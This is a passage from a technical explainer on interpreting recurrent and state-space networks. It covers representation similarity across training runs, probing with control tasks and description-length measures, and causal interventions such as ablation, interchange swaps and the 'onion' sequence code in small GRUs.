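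The images came from only ten classes, however, so the classifier needed few directions. Kornblith and colleagues found that the subspace shared by two such networks had about ten dimensions in the last hidden layer, one for each class. A language model that scores 10,000 words must distinguish many more outputs, so its shared subspace is probably larger.

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on recurrent networks, training 18 LSTM models with 500 units per layer. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and three only copied English. The three models for each language learned from different parts of the data. The researchers ranked the units in the top layer of each encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, by how well other models reproduced them.

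| Ranking | Score | What the top entries mostly tracked |
|---|---|---|
| MaxCorr | Highest correlation with any unit in any other model | Often position in the sentence |
| MinCorr | Best match in each other model, then the worst of those | Mostly position in the sentence |
| LinReg | How well all the units of another model together predict this one | Mostly the identity of the current word |
| SVCCA | Canonical correlation, for directions instead of units | Mostly the identity of the current word |

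They checked the rankings by setting units to zero while a model translated from English to Spanish. Removing the top 50 units lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, by 15 to 20 points. Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3. Removing only the top five SVCCA directions lowered it by 15. These results are much stronger evidence than stability during training because they measure damage to the output. They support the idea that shared activity matters more, though removing the least shared tenth of the units still had some effect.

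The rankings also missed some interpretable units. In all three English–Chinese models, the unit that best detected text inside parentheses ranked fifth by MaxCorr. In one English–French model, the best such unit ranked 140th and detected this text only slightly better than the second-best unit. That model probably spread the information over several units, so comparing single units made the information look run-specific even though the models shared it.

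Differences between runs can affect behaviour too. Ding and colleagues examined 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on deliberately misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The projection-weighted CCA distance between each copy and the best one, calculated from ordinary sentences, had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the gap in accuracy on the misleading set. Some of the run-specific activity was therefore related to how the models behaved on unfamiliar input. In harder tests, where the pretraining seed also varied, the rank correlation was never above 0.25.

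The same researchers showed that similarity results depend heavily on the measure. Projection-weighted CCA placed the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. CKA did not have this problem, but it barely changed until 97% of the components had been deleted. So CCA can exaggerate run-specific differences in small components, while CKA can miss important ones.

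### How far trained RNNs differ

In the largest comparison of recurrent networks, *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), Huang, Singh and colleagues trained 3,400 RNNs on four neuroscience tasks: remembering the latest pulse on each channel, comparing two pulses across a delay, generating sine waves, and tracking a position from speed and direction. Each setting had 50 networks with different starting weights.

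The researchers compared how the states move as well as where they are. For each network, they fitted a linear rule that predicts the next state from recent ones. They then rotated one network's rule to match another's as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference. To estimate sampling error, they split one network's recordings in half and compared the halves in the same way. The differences between separately trained networks were on average about ten times larger, too large to be sampling error.

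Networks trained on harder tasks, with more channels or longer delays, had states that moved more similarly, although their weights were further apart. Larger networks were more alike in both respects when the researchers kept the strength of learning the same across sizes. Otherwise, widening a network can make runs less alike. Huang and colleagues also calculated SVCCA distances, which did not follow these trends consistently. They attribute this to SVCCA treating each state as a separate data point and ignoring how one leads to the next.

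Their method may hide differences because, before fitting the linear rules, they kept only the components needed to explain 99% of the variance and discarded the rest as noisy. If a network keeps output-relevant activity in very small components, the comparison misses it.

Changing the training so that networks departed further from their random starting features made their states move more alike, but their errors on unfamiliar trials, such as trials twice as long, varied more from run to run. Even when networks agree on the training task, the remaining differences between them may therefore matter on other trials.

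Whether a direction counts as shared depends on which networks are compared. Bau and colleagues found a unit in an English–Arabic model that followed verb tense. Its best matches in the other two English–Arabic models had correlations of 0.66 and 0.57, but its strongest match in the models that only copied English was −0.33. Compared only with the copying models, the unit would have looked run-specific. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), both SVCCA and CKA grouped trained RNNs by architecture, so agreement among LSTMs may reflect the LSTM design.

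Agreement between networks also depends on how they were trained. Ordinary training and the weight penalty that Qian and Pehlevan studied both tend to put a memory along a single direction, so fifty such networks could agree closely with one another. A network trained with the activity penalty could solve the same task without that shared direction.

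## Probes and the controls that keep them honest

PCA and CCA find directions that the analyst must then interpret. To build a probe, the analyst first chooses a property, such as the current word's part of speech, and trains a small classifier to predict it from the hidden state. If the classifier succeeds on new text, the state contains information correlated with the property. But high accuracy is easy to reach, since a probe can predict parts of speech with 94% accuracy from the state of an untrained LSTM, and some probes reach 93% on labels that researchers assigned at random.

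### Testing how a GRU does arithmetic

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained GRUs with 15 units to read expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time and output the answer. A network could do this recursively, working out each bracket separately and storing the unfinished outer results, or cumulatively, keeping a single running total and remembering only which signs apply. After the 3, the recursive strategy gives −1, the value of the current bracket, and the cumulative strategy gives 6, which is 5 − 2 + 3.

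The researchers ran the best GRU, with its weights frozen, over many expressions and saved the 15 numbers in its hidden state after every symbol. They also calculated the values each strategy would hold at that point, then fitted linear models, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict those values from the hidden state. They kept the models linear because the GRU's own readout was linear and because the probe was supposed to read out a result rather than compute one.

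The predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones on 5,000 expressions of nine numbers each, which were longer than any in the GRU's training. Comparing two hypotheses on the same states is already a kind of control, because both probes are equally flexible.

The match was only approximate. The decoded total changed smoothly at every symbol, whereas the cumulative strategy's total jumps at each number and stays level in between. The probe also did badly on expressions that nest to the right, such as (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))). These should be easy for the cumulative strategy, because it never has to go back to an earlier sign. The GRU probably does something similar to keeping a running total, but researchers can only use a probe to test strategies they have thought of.

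A probe also needs to be tested on new sequences, because neighboring steps of the same sequence, such as steps 40 and 41, have similar hidden states. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of transformers, divided its questions into five groups and scored each group with a probe trained on the other four.

### What an untrained network already provides

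In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained LSTMs on several tasks, froze them, and trained probes with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on their states. One probe predicted a word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, and another predicted its "supertag", one of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. For comparison, they also probed LSTMs whose weights were still random and calculated the score from always guessing a word's most common tag.

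| Label, share of probe training data | Most common tag | Untrained LSTM, layer 1 | Best layer of trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.1% |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertag, 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| Supertag, 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Supertag, 1% | 62.3% | 60.9% | 83.9% |

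With all the data, the untrained LSTM is only about 3 points behind on parts of speech. It also clearly beats the most-common-tag guess, so its state must hold some context.

A recurrent network with random weights still has a memory, because its state is a fixed function of the words it has read, and the weights mix those words without immediately erasing them. With forget gates near 0.5, the previous word leaves a trace about half as strong as the current one, and the word before that about a quarter as strong. A probe with enough training examples can learn which mixtures go with which tags. Engineers use the same effect in reservoir computing, where they leave the recurrent weights random and train only the readout.

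Zhang and Bowman checked this explanation by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from the hidden state. Every trained LSTM did worse at this than the untrained ones, so the trained networks' advantage on tags doesn't come from a better record of nearby words. Training made grammatical information easier to find, but probably made exact words harder to recover.

The untrained network is also a useful check on comparisons between layers. In most of the trained models, probes predicted parts of speech better from the first layer than from the second. The untrained LSTM had the same pattern (93.7% against 90.5%), so much of the difference may come from the stacked LSTM design rather than from training storing grammar in the lower layer.

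The result of this control depends on how much data the probe gets. Training the network appears to add 3 points when the probe gets all the data and 20 points when it gets 1% of it.

### Random labels for every word

The second control keeps the trained network and randomises the labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each distinct word a random tag, sampled according to the frequencies of the real tags, and used that tag wherever the word occurred. For example, "the" might be tagged as a plural noun in every sentence. Training on text could not have put these labels into the state, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

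They tested this on ELMo, a language model with two LSTM layers that reads text in both directions. These are the results for parts of speech on the first layer.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

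The neural probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the meaningless one. Its high part-of-speech score is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because the probe could have learned much of the task itself. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered its accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't help here.

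Even the linear probe got 71% of the random labels right. It has about 46,000 weights, and the hundred or so most common words make up about half of English text, so it can label many tokens correctly by memorising a few words.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses it to guess the tag. They also probed an untrained LSTM running on ELMo's word vectors. It scored 96.3%, so accuracy alone would suggest that training did almost nothing for the second layer, but the untrained LSTM's selectivity was only 20.6.

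It doesn't follow that the second layer represents parts of speech better.

 
A layer gets high selectivity partly by losing track of which word it has just read, and that loss doesn't improve its grammar.

Random word labels are also the wrong control for properties that persist across words, such as being inside a quotation. An analyst can instead shift the true labels along the text, as in the tests on single units, and retrain the probe on the shifted labels.

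### Weak probes or strong ones

Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between the label $T$ and the representation $R$, which is how much knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R)$$

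A probe's average error in bits (its cross-entropy) can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty $H(T\mid R)$, apart from sampling error. Every probe therefore underestimates the information, and the best probe underestimates it least, so on this view there is no reason to deliberately weaken a probe. Pimentel and colleagues also object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity penalises memorisation, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

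Their next step undermines probing itself. The network computes $R$ from the sentence $S$, and processing can't add information about the label, so

$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$$

If a network gives every sentence its own distinct representation, that representation contains as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would then measure the amount of grammatical information in the sentence, whichever such network produced the representation.

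The equality is less likely to hold for a small recurrent state, although the inequality still does. The two-unit network with a delay of 3 reached the same state from two different histories, and no probe of that state can tell them apart.

Real probes can also miss information that the vectors contain. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. For English parts of speech, 0.23 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, out of 3.61. For Turkish, BERT did worse, with 0.36 bits remaining against fastText's 0.23. In theory that can't happen, because BERT's vector determines the word. The probe couldn't extract everything from the data it had. They concluded that researchers should try to define and measure ease of extraction.

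Much of the disagreement is probably about the word "encode".

The strongest probe is the right one for testing whether a property is recoverable in principle from a hidden state. To test whether the rest of the network could easily use that information, the probe should resemble whatever reads the state, which is often a linear map. A failed linear probe shows only that the property isn't linearly readable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes this point with a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones did.

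### Counting the cost in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a compromise that allows strong probes but penalizes their complexity. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. The measure is the number of bits needed to send the labels, including the bits that describe the probe the receiver uses to decode them.

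In the online version, she sends the first $t_1$ of $n$ labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both people then train the same probe on those labels, use it to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

$$L = t_1\log_2 K + \sum_{j=t_1+1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{q_j}$$

Here $q_j$ is the probability that the latest probe gives to the correct label of item $j$. For example, suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and the first 100 take one bit each to encode. If the probe then needs 0.2 bits per label, the total is 280 bits. If a probe for another property needs 0.9 bits per label until it has seen 500 examples, and 0.2 after that, the total is 560 bits. The two probes end up equally accurate, but the second property was harder to find.

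The variational version penalizes the probe's weights directly and prunes units that don't help enough to offset the penalty. In a probe trained on ELMo's first layer, the three weight layers started with 1,024, 1,000 and 1,000 inputs. Pruning left 664, 55 and 35 when the probe was trained on real part-of-speech tags, and 824, 272 and 260 when it was trained on random labels.

Voita and Titov obtained the following results for the two controls, using the online code and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

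| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random labels | Kilobits, real / random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, probes predict random labels more accurately than parts of speech, but the random labels take far more bits to describe. This description length also barely changed between random seeds, while the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 flipped. On the disputed question of which layer is better for parts of speech, description length agrees with accuracy in favouring layer 1, which needs fewer bits. Selectivity favours layer 2 because random labels are harder to learn there.

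Description length also separates trained networks from random ones. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random matrices, accuracy at labelling phrases fell from 86.4% to 77.6% on the first layer, and the description length grew from 570 to 1,081 kilobits. The measure still depends on the type of probe, so a property stored in a form the probe can't easily read will have a long description or seem absent. The method remains in use, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

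### Readable but unused

A probe can pass these controls and still detect information that the network doesn't use. For example, if a network's hidden states track whether the subject is plural, they will also partly reveal whether the sentence mentions several people. A probe for the second property could then do better on the trained network than on an untrained one, even if nothing in the network uses that property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* doesn't count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability research, partly for this reason.

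Even when the network does use a property, the probe may pick the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked out the weight that a linear probe gives to each principal component:

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here cov is the component's covariance with the target in the sample, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. With 8,000 examples and a target with variance 1, a component with a standard deviation of 0.01 and no real relation to the target typically has a chance covariance of about 0.0001. Without a penalty, its weight is about 1.1, while a component with variance 1 and a real covariance of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.3. The probe then points mostly along the meaningless component, and its accuracy hardly suffers because that component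 barely varies. With $\lambda$ = 10,000, the weights become 0.0001 and 0.13.

The researchers found this pattern in a transformer, Llama-2-7B, with probes for people's birth years. The probe without a penalty had the lowest decoding error, but changing the model's activity along its direction had no useful effect on the predicted decade, while changing it along the ridge probe's direction did. The probes were scored on the same data they were trained on, so some of the first probe's low error is overfitting. The problem also appeared in a small transformer for which the researchers had listed every possible input up to a fixed length, so sampling noise can't be the only cause.

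The formula uses only the recorded activity, so it also applies to recurrent states. But in an oblique network, a strong ridge penalty would suppress the small components that produce the output. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by how well interventions along the probe's direction work, not by decoding accuracy.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a language model's true-or-false answers. The features that the probe weighted most overlapped only weakly with those that affected the answers.

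### Probing Mamba

Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, report a probe that failed on a state-space model. They took the final recurrent state of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, averaged it over one of its two dimensions, and trained a probe on the result to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The probe gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences. The states of unrelated sentences pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. Probes on the model's outputs, which it computes partly from the state, did find some information.

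Small differences between hidden states carry information, although Wagh and Singh describe the probe's input as effectively constant. A probe on the same kind of state reached 79% accuracy on film-review sentiment, where guessing gives about 50%. Subtracting the average state and rescaling each unit before training the probe might have let it recover more of this information.

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) supports examining the recurrent state. Across four Mamba models, the best readout of the state recovered intermediate results better than a readout of the residual stream (the vector passed from layer to layer) on four to six of the six groups of tasks.

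Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, probed two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models received a name, then a long phone book, and had to return that person's number. In a second version, the word "target" marked the right entry, which more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books. For the probe, they replaced the numbers with 20 professions. The right profession was easier to decode, and from earlier layers, when the marker was present. Each layer's state has about a million entries, so even a linear probe has about 20 million weights and is not simple. The comparison is still informative because the probe had the same number of weights in both versions.

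Yarden and colleagues also probed each token's representation, the vector from which a layer computes its gates, for whether the token belonged to the right entry. Without the marker, probes could not read this fully until nearly ten layers in, and the gates took several more layers to reflect it. In some layers that matter for storing the number, a probe could read the token's relevance perfectly while the gates hardly responded to it. Those gates are close to a linear function of the same vector, so the probe had found a direction that their weights largely ignored. Yarden and colleagues treated their probe results as correlations and tested the gates by changing them. Copying the gate values for ten tokens from the marked version into the unmarked one raised accuracy almost to the marked level.

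## Changing the state to see what the network uses

An intervention changes part of the state while the network runs, and the researcher compares the output with that of an undisturbed run. Since nothing else differs between the runs, any difference in output comes from the part that changed. When Yarden and colleagues copied gate values from one run of Mamba-2 into another, the model gave the correct phone number far more often. A probe could not have shown that those gates mattered, because it only reads the state.

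### Removing a part or swapping it

Ablation is the simplest intervention. The researcher holds a unit at zero, or removes the state's component along some direction, and runs the network on the same text. If the current and all later predictions stay the same, the network didn't need that activity on that text. But zero may be a meaningful value. If a unit sits near −1 after singular subjects and near 0 after plural ones, holding it at 0 gives the rest of the network the value that normally follows a plural.

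An interchange intervention avoids this by taking the new value from another run. Suppose the network reads "The keys to the cabinet" (the base) and, separately, "The key to the cabinet" (the source). To test whether a direction $v$ of length 1 carries the number of the subject, the researcher gives the base state the source's value along $v$ and leaves the rest alone:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + v\,(v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h_{\text{base}})$$

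With $v = (0.6, -0.8)$, a base state of (1, 0) and a source state of (0.2, 0.9), the values along $v$ are 0.6 and −0.6. Replacing the base state's value with the source state's gives a new state of (0.28, 0.96). This changes both units but leaves the value along (0.8, 0.6), the direction at right angles to $v$, at 0.8. If the network now gives "is" a higher probability than "are", it uses $v$ to choose the verb. If $v$ only happened to correlate with plural subjects, "are" would still be more probable.

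Swapping the whole state of a pure RNN does not show which parts of it the network uses, because the network must then continue exactly as the source run would. Swapping only part of the state is informative, but it needs a control, since a large enough change in almost any direction alters the output. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* pairs its main edits to Mamba's recurrent state with three edits of the same size in random directions.

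### Two units for singular and plural

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) ablated all 1,300 units of a language model, setting them to zero one at a time, and tested the model on subject-verb agreement. The model was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units that other researchers had trained on Wikipedia. It got a sentence right if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Lakretz and colleagues built most of the sentences from templates, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

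Units 776 and 988 were the only ones whose removal consistently reduced the model's performance to about chance on the hard sentences, in which a noun between the subject and verb differs from the subject in grammatical number.

| Sentence | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys greet the guy | 100% | drop under 10 points | drop under 10 points |
| the boys near the car greet the guy | 92.0% | 48.0% | drop under 10 points |
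| the boy near the cars greets the guy | 87.2% | drop under 10 points | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car kindly greet the guy | 99.2% | 63.7% | drop under 10 points |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets the guy | 91.2% | drop under 10 points | 54.0% |
| sentences from real text | 93.9% | 75.3% | drop under 10 points |

At 92% accuracy on 600 sentences, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so a 44-point drop can't be due to chance, even in a search over about 24,700 pairs of unit and sentence type. Lakretz and colleagues also replicated their main findings in models trained from other random seeds.

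Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Unit 988's input gate opens when a singular subject arrives and is nearly shut during the intervening noun, and its forget gate stays near 1 until the verb. Unit 776's gates do the same for plural subjects. Setting either unit to zero therefore probably leaves it close to its value for the opposite grammatical number, which would explain why removing it causes errors in only one kind of sentence.

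A linear classifier could also read the subject's number from the other units for several words, but its prediction flipped when the second noun arrived, because those units followed the latest noun. Ten of them had output weights that separated singular verbs from plural ones. Removing any one of the ten had little effect, but removing all ten hurt performance even on the easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten did (the researchers drew 1,000 such sets). A probe alone would have found grammatical number throughout the layer without showing that two units carried it over long distances.

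The two number units need a signal for when to hold their values. The researchers trained a regression to predict how deeply each word is nested in the sentence's grammatical structure, and looked at the units with the largest weights. The activity of one of these, unit 1150, rises from the subject to the verb and drops immediately afterward. It has strongly positive connections to the forget gates of units 776 and 988 and strongly negative connections to their input gates, so while active it pushes them to keep their stored values and not update them at new nouns. This part of the account is less certain than the rest. Removing the nesting-related units as a group hurt agreement on hard sentences, but removing unit 1150 alone did not reduce the model's accuracy to chance, so the evidence for its individual role is mainly its timing and weights.

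### When other units make up for the loss

Suppose three units each hold +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and the readout checks the sign of their sum. With a plural subject, zeroing one unit lowers the sum from 3 to 2, and replacing its value with the one from a singular sentence lowers the sum to 1. The answer doesn't change in either case, so testing the units one at a time would suggest that none of them is used, although the readout uses all three. The ten units that followed the latest noun seem to have been redundant in roughly this way. Testing every set of ten among 1,300 units would take more than $10^{24}$ runs, so a researcher needs some other basis for choosing the set.

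It helps to test whether a part is sufficient as well as necessary. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) tests both in Mamba by zeroing groups of dimensions and by copying them from one input's run into another's. The most influential groups scored 0.72 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. No group was sufficient alone, so the paper concludes that the model's behaviour comes from several groups working together.

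A recurrent network can also recover over time from a change to its hidden state. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained RNNs, GRUs and Mamba models to navigate mazes and play simple games. Once a network had adapted to a task, its hidden state followed a closed loop, and it soon returned to the loop when the researchers pushed it off. A single edit to such a state might have almost no effect on later behaviour even if the network depends on the edited activity. Holding that activity fixed at every step, as Radford and colleagues did with the sentiment neuron, is a stronger test than changing it once.

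### Searching for the part to swap

Lakretz and colleagues could go through units one by one, but information that lies along an unknown direction or set of directions has to be found first. Distributed alignment search finds it by training. The researcher states a hypothesis, for example that the network keeps a running count, and works out what the output should be if only the count came from another run. Training then looks for a rotation of the hidden state such that swapping in the first few rotated coordinates from the other run produces that output. The network's weights stay frozen. The score is the share of new pairs of runs on which the swap has the predicted effect.

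*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) applies the method to GRUs and LSTMs that had to see up to 20 items and then output the same number of response symbols. In one LSTM with 20 units, units 12 and 18 followed the count closely on a plot, but swapping both of them between runs transferred the count only 39.9% of the time, and the errors had no consistent pattern. A single learned direction transferred it 82.6% of the time in an LSTM of the same size. Someone looking only at the plot would have concluded, mostly wrongly, that the two units were the counter.

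### The small GRUs that repeat a sequence

This search failed on the small GRUs of Csordás and colleagues, which had to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from a set of 30. The researchers built each test pair by choosing the wanted output, such as "b d a c", and scrambling complementary positions in two copies, giving "x d y c" as the base and "b k a m" as the source. They first guessed that each position has its own directions in the hidden state. If so, copying the contents of positions 1 and 3 from the source's state into the base's should make the network output "b d a c". The search learned a rotation and which rotated coordinates belong to which position, and it could leave some coordinates unassigned.

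The next guess was that the directions hold pairs of neighbouring symbols. That would suit a network that receives each symbol it has just output as its next input, because it could look for the stored pair that starts with that symbol and output the other half. (Repeated symbols would still need some further mechanism.)

Neither guess explained the smallest networks, whose update gates closed slowly and all together. In a network with 1,024 units, by contrast, the gates shut sharply, one group of units after another, so each position ended up in its own units. The researchers called the small networks' code, in which a symbol keeps its direction and its position sets the scale, an onion representation. To test it, they learned a vector $E$ for each symbol and a scale $s_j$ for each position $j$, and replaced one symbol with another by adding

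$$s_j \odot (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^j + \beta j + b$$

where $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned numbers for each unit.

| Units | Swap directions for single symbols | Swap directions for pairs | Change a symbol at its scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
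| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

An edit counts as a success only if the whole repeated sequence matches the prediction. When the researchers fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, so that the scale could no longer shrink exponentially, the last method reached only 21%.

### Storing and peeling layers

Csordás and colleagues also built a toy model of the code, in which each symbol enters the state at 0.4 times the scale of the one before. A two-unit version with four symbols is enough to see how it works. Let a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (−1, 0) and d = (0, −1). After reading "b a c", the state is

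$$1\cdot(0,1) + 0.4\cdot(1,0) + 0.16\cdot(-1,0) = (0.24,\ 1)$$

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the symbol whose vector best matches the state. It then receives that symbol as its next input and subtracts the symbol's vector from the state at the appropriate scale.

| State | Best match | What the network subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| (0.24, 1) | b | 1 × b |
| (0.24, 0) | a | 0.4 × a |
| (−0.16, 0) | c | 0.16 × c |
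| (0, 0) | | |

The scheme works for any sequence because the later symbols can never outweigh the earliest one left. Their scales add up to at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …, or about 0.67, times the scale of that earliest symbol. A factor of 0.5 or more would not guarantee this.

Adding 0.4 × (d − a) turns the sequence into "b d c" and gives the state (−0.16, 0.6). Peeling that state yields b, d and c, and the network reaches exactly the same state when it reads "b d c".

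A linear swap cannot make the same change. Suppose the d comes from the state of another sequence, "a d a", which is (1.16, −0.4). Swapping unit 1 gives (1.16, 1), which peels into "a b b", and swapping unit 2 gives (0.24, −0.4), which peels into "d b a". Neither result has d as its second symbol. No other direction works either, because every direction that contains the second symbol also contains the first at two and a half times the scale.

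The onion code saves a lot of space. With 30 symbols and nine positions, it needs 30 directions and a range of scales, while a network that uses separate directions has to distinguish 270 combinations.

### What the linear methods would have concluded

An analyst using only linear tools would have dismissed most of this memory as noise. In the toy model, the ninth symbol of a sequence would be 0.0007 times the size of the first and would add less than a millionth of the variance, so any cut based on principal components would drop it. In the real networks with 64 units, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence 1% of the time and a probe with a hidden layer 4% of the time. A newly trained GRU recovered it 98% of the time when it received its own outputs as inputs and 25% when it didn't. To recover the sequence reliably, a probe has to subtract each symbol before looking for the next, and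 one designed to do this succeeded 97% of the time.

The control networks without feedback support the negative result better at 64 units than at 48. Swapping pairs worked 95% of the time in the 64-unit controls but only 18% of the time in the 48-unit controls, which had not learned the task well. This makes the search's failure at 48 units, the smallest size, harder to interpret.

A high score for the magnitude edit is compatible with both codes, since the edit also worked 94% of the time in the largest networks, which keep positions in separate directions. The learned scales differ from unit to unit, so they can probably imitate gates that shut one after another. The evidence for the onion code in the small networks is therefore the edit combined with the failed linear swaps, the slow gates and the probes.

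The code suits a task in which the network repeats a list in order. A network that needed only the fifth symbol would first have to remove the four before it. Csordás and colleagues did not test whether LSTMs, state-space models or transformers use a similar code. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists the code as a counterexample to the view that all features are directions, along with the circles on which some transformers place the days of the week.

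*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) later tested the onion account on sequences of phonemes, the speech sounds that make up words. Each sound's contribution shrank with its position, as predicted, but its direction also turned from one position to the next. A "spiral" method that accounted for the turning held up better than the onion method, which got much worse from the fourth position on.

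McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, replaced a GRU's entire final state instead of editing a part. Their GRUs copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. The researchers gave each letter a vector $f_i$ and each position a vector $r_i$, multiplied every entry of one by every entry of the other, and added up the results:

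$$h \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

They fitted the vectors, $W$ and $b$ to the states of the trained network and fed the formula's output to the half of the network that produces the answer. In all ten networks trained to reverse lists, the entire answer was correct at least 99.98% of the time when an item's position was defined by its distance from both ends of the list. A version that ignored order did badly, as expected for a task that depends on order.

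The onion code also fits this formula. If each position vector is a single number, the formula adds the letters' vectors at different scales. A linear map can recover each letter separately if the position vectors are linearly independent, which single numbers can't be. So the small GRUs build their memory by addition and use a non-linear step only to read it back.

### States the network never visits

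The two failed swaps in the toy example produced (1.16, 1) and (0.24, −0.4). No three-symbol sequence leads to either state, so what the network does there is weak evidence of how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions usually produce such unnatural states. If the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. In the paper's tests on language models, three common kinds of intervention all moved the states away from their natural range.

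Often this does no harm, for instance when the later weights map the stray component to zero. But an edit can also produce the expected output for the wrong reason. In one of their examples, a network has two hidden states for class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and two for class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer computes $x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4$ and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. It outputs zero for all four states. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now outputs 0.5. The network then outputs A, as the researcher hoped, but only because the edit activated a unit that is inactive for all the original states. Such an edit can also appear harmless in one context and change the output in another.

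Their partial remedy adds a penalty to the search for directions, which pulls each edited state towards the average of natural states that have the intended values. On synthetic data, this cut the distance between edited and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the swaps still worked more than 99% of the time. The directions also generalized better to classes left out of the search. But the penalty doesn't distinguish harmful departures from natural states from harmless ones, and a smaller departure can still activate a unit that was inactive.

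### Maps that fit any hypothesis

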